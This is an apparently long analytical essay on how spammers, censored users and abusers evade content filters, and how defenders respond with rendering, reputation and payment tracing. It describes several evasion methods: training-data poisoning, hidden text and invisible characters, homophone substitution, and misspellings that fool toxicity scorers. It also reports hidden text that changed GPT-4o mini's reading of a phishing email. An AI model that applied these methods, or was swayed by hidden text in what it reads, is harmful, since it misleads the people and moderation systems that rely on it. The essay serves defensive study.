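The third reply is to predict what the spammer will do. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game in which the spammer incurs a penalty for changing words and receives a reward for getting a message delivered. The spammer finds the set of changes with the smallest penalty that gets a message past naive Bayes. For each message that looks legitimate, the improved filter works out which spam messages such a spammer would have turned into exactly this text, and adds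 their probability to the evidence that the message is spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Plain naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each, plain naive Bayes missed all 481, while the improved filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, plain naive Bayes missed 408 and the improved filter missed 164.

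The improved filter did about as well against added words as plain naive Bayes does when spammers don't alter their messages, but it did clearly worse against synonyms. Both results depend on strong assumptions: the spammer and the filter's designer know each other's costs, and the spammer believes the filter is still plain naive Bayes. The correction also applies only to messages so close to the threshold that undoing a single change would get them blocked, so a spammer who added a few more words than necessary would escape it. The experiments don't test this, because they include only spammers who make the lowest-cost change that gets a message through.

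Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, updating the filter's weights each time, and it never settled. Spammers used the strongest good words, so those words became common in spam and lost their value. Spammers then dropped them, which made them good words again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Scientists similarly stopped using certain words once they were known as signs of ChatGPT, which matches the first half of this cycle.

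### Training on the attacker's mail

Retraining is also vulnerable because spammers write much of the mail that the filter learns from. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed how an attacker could exploit this in SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker sends messages stuffed with words common in legitimate mail. The user or the filter correctly labels these messages as spam, and the next retraining raises the spam score of every word in them. Legitimate mail that contains those words then starts to look like spam.

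With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. These false rejects help a spammer because a user who keeps losing real mail will switch the filter off, and then all the spam arrives. A second attack aimed to block one specific message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed its classification in 60% of cases.

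The 1% figure is a share of the number of messages. In the strongest practical version of the attack, each attack message contained 90,000 words. When these made up 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the other mail combined. A filter that checked the size of its training messages would detect this version, although Nelson and colleagues expect attackers could adapt to such checks.

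Their main defence tests each message before the filter learns from it. It trains small filters with and without the message and compares their errors on 50 other messages. In a preliminary experiment, it identified every broad attack message and wrongly flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the attack targeting a single message, because the damage appears only when the target arrives, and the 50 messages may include none like it.

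Poisoning a filter so that it delivers spam looks harder. In another of Graham-Cumming's tests, reported in Virus Bulletin, 341,700 extra messages with one random word each lowered the share of spam caught from 99.8% to just under 97%. The filter in that test trained itself on its own classifications, and Graham-Cumming notes that deleting rare words from its database would have stopped the attack.

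### When the filter and the reader get different texts

Padding an advertisement with hundreds of stray words makes it look suspicious if the recipient can see them. But a filter usually works on the source of an email, which can differ from what the recipient sees on screen.

Spammers first exploited the difference on a large scale by putting the message inside an attached picture, where the recipient can read it but a text filter finds no words. Biggio and Roli date the trick to 2005, and it became very common in 2006 and 2007. Filter developers responded by fingerprinting known spam images and using software that recognises text in pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated sign-ups, and developers trained classifiers on visual features instead. Image spam later declined, but the trick is still used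 in phishing emails, which try to deceive people into giving up passwords or money. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) reports that 47% of 386 manually analysed phishing emails showed the main message as an image.

Spammers can also do the opposite and put words in an email's source that the recipient never sees. Most email can carry the same formatting code as a web page, which a sender can use to make text tiny, transparent or the colour of its background. Of the same 386 emails, 15% contained passages of meaningful text hidden this way. Good words hidden in an email count towards the filter's sum without making the message less credible to the recipient.

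Cisco Talos, a security research group, monitored the use of hidden text in emails, which it calls "hidden text salting", from March 2024 to July 2025. Some senders put invisible characters between the letters of brand names, which breaks up the words that a filter searches for. Others added whole paragraphs of hidden text. One phishing email in English contained hidden French words, and Microsoft's language detection labelled the message as French, which could lead a filter to apply the wrong checks.

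Talos also found concealment much more often in spam than in legitimate mail, but it compared messages that customers had reclassified, so the result describes disputed cases rather than email as a whole. Legitimate senders also hide content. Marketing emails contain invisible tracking images, and many messages include separate layouts for phones and large screens but show only one.

A language model can have the same weakness if it receives the raw source. Talos gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the full source of a phishing email about an expiring password. The model rated the email's intent as "neutral", and a short hidden addition changed that to "positive". With another addition, the model described the email as scheduling a meeting instead of requesting action. Both demonstrations used the same message and a model that is now old, and they don't measure how often such additions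 succeed. They do show that understanding language doesn't protect a model that can't tell which words the recipient will see.

### What the 2026 data add

Three security companies have since published observations of real attacks. The largest set comes from Microsoft (2026). On 8 February 2026, its search for a rare class of invisible characters matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, mostly fake offers of business finance in which the characters split words such as "funding". The daily count peaked at 2.37 million and stayed high on weekdays for about three months.

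According to Microsoft, checks that did not depend on the characters, such as sender or link reputation, flagged more than 99% of these messages. The figure covers all these checks combined, so it is weak evidence of how well a word-based filter would have done alone. The same campaign ran before it adopted the characters and after it dropped them, and a signature for the characters would have missed it in both periods.

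Since April 2026, Barracuda has counted more than a million phishing emails that combined a visible offer of rewards or gift cards with hidden stories and project notes. The hidden text included words such as "puppy", "training" and "notes" to offset "rewards" and "expires". This is the good word attack of 2005, with the added words hidden from the reader. Barracuda says generative AI lets senders write a different innocent story for every message, so filters can't recognise the padding by its repetition. Barracuda gives no total for comparison, so its count doesn't show how common the method is.

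Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime, describe two emails from 2026 that seem to target AI-based filters. One contained hidden text from an Adidas newsletter and the other a passage from a romance novel. Sublime's system caught both, and its AI analyst described the passage as irrelevant material meant to evade spam filters. Wescott told the trade news site IT Brew, "We did not see it work", although he could imagine cases where it would.

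This evidence doesn't show how often hidden text succeeds. Security companies know much more about the attacks they caught than about those they missed, and they have products to sell. Virus Bulletin noticed the same problem in 2006, when companies selling Bayesian filters said that adding words hardly helped spammers, while companies selling other kinds of filter said that it worked.

### Checking the message as displayed

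The remedy for hidden text is to run the checks on what the recipient will see. In Apache's *Bug 3139*, SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason proposed in March 2004 that rules for the body of a message should ignore invisible text, while rules for the raw source should keep it. A year later, he couldn't find an example in recent spam to test the change on.

The simplest version removes invisible characters and passages before any other check runs. Microsoft and Talos recommend it, and it also protects language models that read email. Removing hidden text requires a list of the ways to hide it, and Barracuda found senders who combined several methods so that the text would stay hidden if a security tool undid one of them.

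A more thorough version uses the rendering engine, the software that displays the email. In 2010, Moens and colleagues used data from this engine to detect hidden passages and reconstruct the text that a person would see, as *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) recounts. Hossary and Tomasin (2025), in *VBSF*, go further and render every incoming email as it would appear on the user's screen before classifying it. Microsoft's filter can also take a picture of a message and extract the text from the picture. With this approach, the designer doesn't need to know how a sender hid the words, because words that don't appear on the screen never reach the classifier.

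The discarded text is still useful as evidence. Few honest senders split the word "funding" with invisible characters, so those characters are a strong sign of abuse, just as a known misspelling of "viagra" was for SpamAssassin. But the first version of Microsoft's search also flagged messages with the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters.

Rendering also has limits. Software that reads text from images must handle the noise that spammers added after 2005. Email programs display the same source differently, and Talos found styling aimed at Outlook, so a filter may render a version the recipient never sees.

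Most importantly, rendering doesn't stop spammers from adding good words in plain view. It only forces them to show those words to the recipient, who may then distrust the message. A policy in training has no recipient to persuade, so it can pad its answers openly.

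## Banned words on Instagram and Weibo

It matters little to a spammer if some readers don't understand a disguised message, because millions of others receive it. People who want to discuss a banned subject on a social network have a harder task, because the readers they want must be able to find the post and understand it. Platforms often check posts against a blocklist, a list of words they refuse to publish or to show in search results. Researchers have studied ways around such lists on Instagram, where users invented new spellings, and on Sina Weibo, a Chinese network similar to Twitter, where the researchers generated the substitutes by computer.

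### New spellings on Instagram

In 2012, after criticism in the press, Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders. It blocked searches for some tags and showed a warning before the results for others. The restrictions applied to particular strings of letters, so the same post stayed searchable under a tag Instagram hadn't listed.

In *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied about 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. They couldn't search for blocked tags directly, so they started from nine related tags that still worked and collected posts for 30 days. They took the 222 most popular tags about eating disorders in those posts and removed the ambiguous ones and those about recovery. This left 72 tags, which they used to find 6.5 million posts.

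Among the 200 most popular tags in that collection, they found 17 that Instagram had restricted. For each, they wrote a search pattern that allowed for changed or extra letters and checked the matches by hand. This produced 672 variant spellings, about 40 per restricted tag. The 2.5 million posts are those that carried a restricted tag or one of its variants.

The variants moved further from the original spellings over time. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, measured this in the same posts with edit distance, the smallest number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into another. "Weather" and "wethur", for example, are two edits apart. Variants three or four edits from the original became much more common after the restrictions.

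Edit distance overstates how ingenious these variants were. Five of the six most popular ones at three or four steps only added digits, underscores or repeated letters, and each repeated letter counts as another step. A program that strips digits and underscores and collapses repeated letters would undo all five.

Chancellor and colleagues also found 15% to 30% more participation and support in the communities that used variants. The other tags on these posts more often expressed self-harm and vulnerability. This suggests that the community stayed active under its new labels, with more worrying posts than under the old ones.

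### Did the ban cause the change?

New spellings could have become more common after 2012 even without a ban, since slang changes and Instagram was growing. Stewart and colleagues therefore compared Instagram with Twitter, which did not restrict these tags. They used 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014 that contained a tag restricted on Instagram or a variant of one.

| | Instagram | Twitter |
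|---|---|---|
| Restricted the tags | Yes, around April 2012 | No |
| Posts with at least one variant | 51.9% | 15.0% |
| Difference in that share before and after April 2012 | 13.1 points | 3.4 points (not significant) |

The variants on Twitter were also simpler. Of the 608 tweets that contained one, only 23 had a variant more than one step from the original.

This is good evidence that the restrictions caused much of the respelling, though the Twitter sample is small and covers only three months before the ban, and the two networks had somewhat different users. The Instagram collection probably included posts with a blocked tag only if they also carried a tag the researchers could search for, which would inflate the share of variants there. But that bias alone would not produce a rise after April 2012.

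The evidence that the ban increased participation is much weaker, because people who use variants may differ from those who don't. When Stewart and colleagues adjusted for how much attention each member usually received, posts with a variant got neither more likes nor more comments, although variants further from the original got slightly more likes. The 15% to 30% difference may therefore be due more to the people who used variants than to the variants themselves. The same doubt applies to the more worrying content, since the people who posted it might have done so under any tag.

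Newcomers drove the change in spelling. Members were most likely to use variants in their first weeks and then gradually returned to standard spellings, but each new group used more variants than the last. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have wanted to prove that they belonged, or to claim a tag of their own. Some may also have been former members whom Instagram had banned, returning with new accounts and stranger spellings.

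### Posts without tags

Users can also avoid a tag ban by not using tags. In *Beyond the hashtag*, Gerrard (2018) looked for accounts in this community through their names and profile descriptions on Instagram, and through topics and recommendations on the blogging site Tumblr. Only 779 of the 2,612 posts she examined had a hashtag. Users recognised each other by other signals, such as phrases in their profiles. Some profiles also stated that the account did not promote anything, which Gerrard reads partly as a message to moderators.

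The platforms' recommendation systems helped people find these posts. Gerrard did not post anything, follow anyone or like any posts, but after she browsed and saved some, the platforms began to suggest similar ones. Banning searches for a tag does not affect posts that reach users this way.

Gerrard thinks users left out hashtags because they knew platforms monitored hashtags. Her data come from a single period, so they can't show that tagging declined after the ban, and many people leave out tags for unrelated reasons. Her explanation also doesn't fit the difference between platforms well. Tumblr blocked no searches and only displayed a message offering support, yet 22% of the posts there had tags, compared with 35% on Instagram. Gerrard collected the two samples with different search methods, so this comparison is only suggestive.

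### Random substitutes on Weibo

Chinese has many characters for each sound, so a writer can replace a word with characters that sound the same but mean something else. Weibo users, for example, wrote "river crab" in place of "harmonise", a slang term for censorship, because the two sound alike in Chinese. Once a pun becomes popular, censors can add it to their list. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015), in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, wrote a program that avoids this by choosing substitutes at random.

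For each character in a censored word, the program finds other characters with the same sound, ignoring tone. It ranks the possible combinations by how common their characters are and picks one of the top 20 at random. It also shortens words of four or more characters to two or three, because long strings rarely occur by chance and censors could block them without affecting many other posts.

The researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had censored and posted each one twice from new accounts, once with the original words and once with substitutes. They then checked every minute for 48 hours whether the posts were still visible.

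| | Original words | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Posts submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Published | 552 | 576 |
| Removed individually | 31 | 177 |
| Lost when Weibo blocked or froze the account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |
| Average time until individual removal | 1.3 hours | 3.94 hours |

Posts with substitutes were slightly more likely to be published, and those that Weibo removed individually lasted three times as long, which gave people more time to read and forward them. But about 41% of the published posts in each group had disappeared after two days, so the substitutes didn't improve a post's chance of staying up.

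The survival times cover only posts that Weibo removed individually. Most of the lost originals disappeared with an account, so the 1.3-hour average comes from only 31 posts. Many of the posts concerned old events, and the new accounts had no followers. Weibo removed posts about recent events more often, so a popular account discussing current news would probably have had more posts removed.

The researchers couldn't see who or what removed the posts. Human reviewers are the most likely explanation, because earlier work by King and colleagues found that many people checked posts in addition to the keyword filter. A person who reads the whole post can work out the missing word, but takes longer than a program searching for a string.

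Readers could usually follow the altered posts too. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues paid 22 Chinese speakers to read them, with three people reading each post. For 605 of the 608 posts, most readers reported no difficulty. However, they were judging their own understanding, and they knew that some words had been replaced. They correctly guessed all the original keywords in only 30% of readings and at least half of the keywords in 60%, so many evidently got the gist without recovering every censored word.

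### What it would cost to block every substitute

Weibo's filter will miss the substitutes (false accepts) unless Weibo adds them to its list, but adding them will also block ordinary posts that contain the same characters (false rejects). Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimated the number of false rejects by searching 11.7 million ordinary posts for the substitutes for 422 censored keywords, then scaling the result to the roughly 100 million posts Weibo carried each day.

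They estimated about 47,000 innocent posts per keyword per day. For all 422 keywords, that is nearly 20 million posts a day, or a fifth of everything published on Weibo. The true number may be higher, because their published procedure divides the matches for each keyword by its number of substitutes. That would make 47,000 the average for one substitute rather than the total for all 20.

Paying people to check the matches would avoid most of the false rejects. But at 50 posts a minute, one person would need more than 15 hours to read 47,000 posts. If each of 422 keywords matched that many posts a day, Weibo would need over 800 people working eight hours a day to check them.

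Unlike a misspelled "viagra", the substitutes the program chooses consist of characters that honest users write all the time, so blocking them also blocks many unrelated posts. A match is weak evidence that a post is about the censored subject, and no list of strings can separate the two uses because the strings are identical.

Instagram's users could not have used random substitutes in this way, because a hashtag gathers posts only if many people spell it the same way. A platform can find a spelling that thousands of people share and add it to the list. Someone reading a Weibo post has already found it and can work out the word from the rest of the text, so every post can use a different substitute.

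### Weibo's campaign of 2022

On 13 July 2022, Weibo announced a campaign against sound-alike characters and "misspelled" words that spread what it called harmful information. The company planned more inspections and a better model for identifying keywords, according to a What's on Weibo article quoted in the Language Log post *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction* (2022). It also asked users to report violations and write standard characters.

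In the same week, some users were discussing bank protests in Henan province by calling Henan "Holland", whose Chinese name sounds similar. They called bank deposits "tulips", which doesn't sound like the original term, so a filter could not detect it by sound. Victor Mair, who wrote the Language Log post, predicted that the censors would never keep up with such inventions.

A reader, Michael Watts, replied that they didn't have to. If people post under their own names, the state can identify a forbidden message a week later and punish its author, and the fear of punishment discourages others. Neither offered measurements, but Watts's point explains how a censor can tolerate many false accepts at the moment of posting, since punishment deters writers even if the filter never improves.

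### Toxicity scores instead of word lists

A blocklist ignores the sentence around a word. A learned toxicity scorer is a model trained on people's ratings of comments to score how abusive a new text seems. In 2017, Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched Perspective, a widely used scorer trained on comments rated by panels of ten people.

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested the API on nine insulting phrases from its demonstration website. They made small changes, such as adding a dot inside a word, until the toxicity score fell. They also inserted "not" to make the phrases harmless. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) repeated the spelling changes and tried their own attack, which removed all spaces and added the word "love". The table shows the scores for three of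 the phrases.

| Phrase | 2017: original | 2017: altered spelling | 2017: with "not" | 2018: same altered spelling | 2018: no spaces, plus "love" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89% | 17% | 83% | 82% | 35% |
| "They are stupid and ignorant with no class" | 91% | 11% | 84% | 53% | 37% |
| "If they voted for Hilary they are idiots" | 90% | 12% | 81% | 70% | 15% |

In 2017, a site that blocked everything Perspective scored above 50% would have published all three misspelled insults and rejected all three harmless versions. Perspective evidently relied heavily on individual words, although it had learned their importance from examples. Hosseini and colleagues also noticed that misspellings that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so an evader could build a dictionary of them.

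By 2018, Google had updated Perspective and the old misspellings worked less well, but the new attack lowered the toxicity scores of all nine phrases to under 40%, the limit for "unlikely to be considered toxic". It was also still easy to make harmless text score as toxic. Adding a swear word to "You are great" raised its score from 3% to 82%.

*Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that Perspective has not significantly improved since Hosseini and colleagues tested it. The 2018 scores seem to contradict this, but Gröndahl and colleagues repeated only the misspellings, and the 2026 paper is about negation. Google may have improved how Perspective handles misspellings but not how it handles negation.

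Gröndahl and colleagues also tested seven hate speech classifiers from published research. They scored each one with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a classifier finds most of the hate speech and raises few false alarms. Their "love" attack reduced the scores of all five classifiers that read whole words to 0.01 or less. Without spaces, the whole sentence becomes a single unknown word, so "love" is the only word these classifiers recognise. The scores of the two classifiers that read short sequences of characters fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55, since most of those sequences survive when the spaces are removed.

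Retraining on altered examples restored most of the performance lost to added words, much as it had for spam filters. It barely helped the word-based classifiers when spaces were missing, because every run-together sentence is a new unknown word. For the character-based classifiers, removing the spaces from all texts, in training and in use, worked better and lowered F1 by at most 0.03. This defense covers any arrangement of spaces, including ones nobody has tried, because the classifier no longer receives the feature that the evader controls.

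### What newer language models catch

Large language models can use context and recognize many common disguises. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tested seven models on false statements about COVID-19. They altered up to about half the words in each of 20 sentences, using seven methods that ranged from changed letters to code words.

They describe the evader's aim as a product. If U(d) is the share of readers who understand a text after d changes, and D(d) is the probability that the platform detects it, the evader wants the number of changes that maximises

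U(d) × (1 − D(d))

Suppose 90% of readers understand a lightly altered post and the platform catches it 80% of the time. Multiplying the share of readers who understand the post by its chance of escaping detection gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If a heavier disguise lowers comprehension to 45% and detection to 50%, the product rises to about 0.23, so the evader gains even though half as many readers understand the post.

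In the experiment, changed letters and sound-alike spellings did little to prevent detection. GPT-4o mini, for example, still flagged more than 80% of the sentences with changed letters at the highest level. Fewer than three code words were enough to get half of the sentences past it, but it could work out the original word behind a single code word only 40% of the time.

The study's main weakness is that Fillies and colleagues used the models' ability to recover words as a proxy for human understanding. A community that shares a code understands it much better than a model that has never seen it, and the readers on Weibo followed the gist of posts without recovering every word. Disguised posts may therefore be easier for their intended readers to understand than these results suggest.

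Disguises in real posts have proved harder to catch. For *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 posts with sound-alike replacements from RedNote, another Chinese network. Half were offensive, and the other half used them playfully or by mistake. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, missed 114 of the 250 offensive posts and wrongly flagged 19 of the others. One post literally meant that a building was sheltered from the wind, but read aloud it sounded like an insult about an idiot going crazy. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o wrote that it had checked for sound-alikes and found none.

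Giving the models a transcription of each post's pronunciation helped. GPT-4o then missed 125 offensive posts instead of 141, though its false alarms rose from 6 to 9. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) also uses pronunciation, with a map of sound-alike characters to find every string that could stand for a known toxic word. It then uses the context to discard the innocent matches. A plain blocklist would reject those too, which was the main problem with blocking in the Weibo study.

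Guo and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 45% of which contained coded language. Given a description of eleven ways to encode a meaning, GPT-5.4 judged 84% of posts correctly. Two older kinds of classifier that learn from words or character sequences reached only 68% when tested on keywords absent from their training data.

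The description also raised the share of individual coded expressions that GPT-5.4 found from 48% to 62%, but the share of the expressions it marked that were really coded fell from 79% to 71%. On 800 Chinese reviews, with the same description, accuracy on whole posts was 70% for GPT-5.4 and 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers prompted these models themselves, and a platform's own moderation system may do better or worse.

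Firoozfar and colleagues recommend this kind of detection for a first screening but warn against using it to remove posts automatically. It raises false alarms, and even a correctly identified code word doesn't show that a post breaks any rule, because people use coded language both to spread abuse and to protect themselves when they talk about sensitive subjects.

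## Spam defences that check the sender and the payment

Filters based on rules, word weights or language models classify a message by its text, which a spammer can easily rewrite. Other defences target things a spammer has to buy or earn, such as an account that accepts card payments or a sender that mail providers trust. The strength of these defences depends on how much money and time the spammer needs to replace what the defender has blocked.

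### Following spam to the bank

Most spammers who advertise pills work for an affiliate program, a business that runs the online shops, collects the payments and arranges delivery. The program typically pays the spammer 30% to 50% of each sale. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed this trade from the email to the parcel in *Click Trajectories*. Between August and October 2010 they collected almost a billion links from spam, and their software visited the domains behind 98% of them. They sorted the shops selling drugs, imitation luxury goods and pirated software into 45 affiliate programs.

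They then tried to place 120 orders, using a new prepaid Visa card for each. Of these, 76 were authorised and 56 led to a completed payment. Goods arrived for 49 of those 56.

Each authorised order revealed which bank collected the money for the seller. The 76 orders went through 13 banks, according to the paper's text, although one of its tables lists 14. When Levchenko and colleagues weighted each program by the amount of spam advertising it, three banks covered more than 95% of the total. These banks were in Azerbaijan, St Kitts and Nevis, and Latvia, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011).

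The 95% figure is based on the assumption that all shops in a program use the same bank, which was true of the test orders with two exceptions. It also covers only the three kinds of goods in the study, which accounted for 38% of the links.

### Why a bank is harder to replace than a domain name

Levchenko and colleagues compared what spammers would have to do if defenders took away different parts of their business.

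| What the spammer needs | Supply | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web server | Thousands of hosting companies, millions of hijacked computers | $5 to $200 per 1,000 hijacked computers, or from $30 a month for a rented server |
| Account for card payments | Few banks willing to take such customers | Setup fees, money held back by the bank, and a wait of at least five days |

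*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains that banks are so careful because a seller's bank has to cover the loss if customers dispute their payments after the seller has disappeared. Banks therefore commonly hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A shop that takes $1 million a month would have about $600,000 locked up under a 180-day delay, and it could lose all of that if the bank closed the account after a complaint. By contrast, a spammer can replace a lost domain name within minutes.

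Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering from the major programs for four months after the main study. Many programs still used the same bank. Those that had switched mostly moved to other banks already on the list, and only one new bank appeared.

One proposal was for American banks to refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers. A few test orders would show which bank a seller had moved to, so defenders could update their list of banks faster than sellers could open new accounts. SpamAssassin's developers, by contrast, needed months to release a rule that a spammer could evade in a minute.

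### What happened when accounts closed

Brand owners and card companies targeted the sellers' accounts instead. A brand owner would place a test order for a counterfeit product, trace the payment and complain to the card network, which could fine the seller's bank if the bank did nothing. In June 2011 Visa raised its fines and tightened its rules for banks with high-risk customers.

McCoy and colleagues followed 25 drug programs and 15 software programs over two years. They attempted 676 orders, 429 of which succeeded, and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. Nearly every account named in a complaint disappeared from their orders within 30 days. The table shows what happened the next time they ordered from a program after one of its accounts went out of use.

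| Next order | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No later order succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints drove most sellers to another bank, but few drug sellers stopped selling. For software, the share of accounts with no later successful order was twice as high after a complaint. That is only six accounts, but what the sellers wrote supports the same conclusion. In November 2011 a large software company began to complain about every program selling pirated software and about each new account they opened. That month, one program told its spammers that it was closing until it found another way to take payments. A member of a Russian-language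 forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated software.

The software company was not solely responsible for these results, because one of the four banks that had handled most software payments ran into trouble at about the same time, during a Baltic banking crisis. Brand owners also chose which accounts to report, and some accounts in the "no complaint" columns may have closed under pressure that McCoy and colleagues didn't know about. The study counted accounts and orders rather than emails, so it doesn't show whether people received less spam.

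### How sellers screened out test buyers

Complaints depended on test orders, so sellers tried to recognise the people who placed them. Fourteen drug programs telephoned customers to confirm their orders. Some asked for a scan of a driving licence or credit card, and one asked for a prescription. Others refused orders from internet addresses or with types of card they associated with test buyers, or sold only to existing customers.

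The sellers were now running their own verifier, and it rejected some genuine orders. After one program began to demand photo identification from new customers, a spammer who advertised for it reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Sellers kept screening orders anyway. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes how, by 2016, specialised payment companies were filtering out test orders on behalf of counterfeit sellers and sharing blacklists with one another.

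Other sellers found gaps in the complaint procedure. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it, so two programs that sold software dropped the complaining company's products and kept selling other companies' software through the same banks. Some programs that sold drugs replaced brand names with generic ones, such as sildenafil citrate for Viagra, at the risk of losing customers who didn't know the generic name.

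Sellers also began to mislabel their sales. Every card payment carries a code for the type of goods. In 2010, when sellers had little reason to falsify the code, it was correct for close to 90% of the drug sales in the study. Visa then singled out the drug codes for stricter treatment, and in the last two months of the study, about 70% of drug sales had a wrong code, such as the one for cosmetics or groceries.

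Replacing the card networks was harder. Software sellers who tried PayPal or Bitcoin had not succeeded by 2012, according to McCoy and colleagues. But closing card accounts only hurts spammers who sell by card. Virus Bulletin pointed out in 2011 that a significant part of spam didn't directly sell goods, and phishers who steal passwords don't need to take card payments.

### Tying a message to a domain

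Checking the sender works against all kinds of spam, but the original email system has no way to do it, so anyone can put any address in the "From" line. Three standards now let a receiving server check which domain a message came from.

1. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the machine. The owner of a domain publishes a list of the internet addresses that may send its mail. The list is in the domain name system, the public directory that computers use to look up domains. The receiving server looks up the list and checks whether the sending machine is on it.
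2. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a signature. The sending server signs the message with a secret key, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a public key from the same directory. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key.
3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks the "From" line. As Word to the Wise, an email consultancy, explains, it compares the domain in that line with the domains that passed SPF and DKIM. At least one has to match. The domain's owner can also publish instructions on what to do with messages that fail.

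Suppose a spammer owns the domain pills.example and sends an email with bank.example in the "From" line. The spammer can make SPF and DKIM pass for pills.example, but DMARC fails because the "From" line names a different domain. If the spammer puts pills.example in the "From" line instead, all three checks pass because the message really does come from that domain, even though it is still spam.

Spammers can therefore meet all three standards by buying a domain name and doing a little setup. SPF's promoters expected this. Wong included a chapter for spammers in *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment* and used its headings to tell them to publish SPF records, buy their own domains and try to fool reputation services.

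In *How is E-mail Sender Authentication Used and Misused?*, Mori, Takahashi and colleagues (2011) studied almost 4 million messages sent to a company network over a month. Between 21% and 37% of known spam domains had SPF records, compared with 58% of the 500 most popular websites. Some of the spammers' records authorised every IP address on the internet, so their mail would pass the SPF check from any hijacked computer.

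About 46% of the legitimate messages passed SPF, as did 11% of the spam. A pass multiplied the odds that a message was legitimate by about four, the same as the word "Thursday" in the earlier example of a statistical filter, and a spammer can get a pass nearly as easily as adding that word. Almost 8% of legitimate messages got a "fail" or "soft fail", often because somebody had forwarded them through another server. The network had already rejected many messages from hijacked computers before this count, so the figures for all incoming spam would differ.

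### Making past conduct count

When spammers authenticate their mail, a reputation service can keep a record for each domain. The trade magazine eWeek therefore argued that these spammers were "playing right into our hands". *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how Google's Gmail kept such records.

Gmail gives each domain a score from 0 to 100, roughly the percentage of its mail that is legitimate. The score changes when users click "Report spam" or "Not spam", and when the automatic filter classifies a message. Hearn (2014), who spent about four and a half years on Gmail's abuse team, explains in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* that users' clicks count much more than the filter's verdicts. A delivered message that a user leaves unmarked counts in the sender's favour.

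Gmail gave each sending domain a score. It treated mail from domains below a low threshold as spam and mail from domains above a high threshold as legitimate, and a statistical filter handled the rest. Most domains scored either below 5 or above 80, according to *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a reader's summary of Taylor's paper. In *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, Buchheit (2007), who created Gmail, gives the example of eBay, whose score of 98.2 was enough for Gmail to accept its mail automatically.

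Adding good words to a message doesn't help a domain with a score near zero, because the score applies to the domain whatever the message says. A new domain costs under a dollar, so Google made replacement more expensive by also scoring other features, such as the links in a message and the address of the sending machine. Bad scores spread between features that appear together. According to Hearn, a spammer who buys new domains and machines but forgets to change one small detail of the messages loses the use of everything new.

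Links are especially useful to score because customers need them to reach the shop. Some spammers broke their links apart and asked readers to reassemble them. Many readers couldn't or wouldn't, and profits fell.

Google also made probing harder by not sorting the spam folder by score. Sorting would help users find legitimate mail, but Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen warn in *The War Against Spam* that it would also help spammers, who regularly test whether their messages arrive. Scores would let them see how close each attempt came to getting through.

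### Built, borrowed and stolen reputations

Spammers can get around a reputation system by sending from a provider with a good reputation. In 2006 Gmail opened sign-ups to everyone, and within months more than half of the mail leaving Gmail was spam, according to *Abuse at scale* (Hearn, 2012). Those messages passed authentication because they did come from Gmail, and other providers could hardly block all of its users. Spammers could also use their accounts to mark their own messages as "not spam".

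Google responded by making accounts more expensive. It looked for signs of automated sign-up and asked suspicious users to verify a phone number. Dealers had sold Gmail accounts for about $25 per thousand, but by 2012 they usually charged $120 to $150. Hearn considered bulk spam uneconomic at that price.

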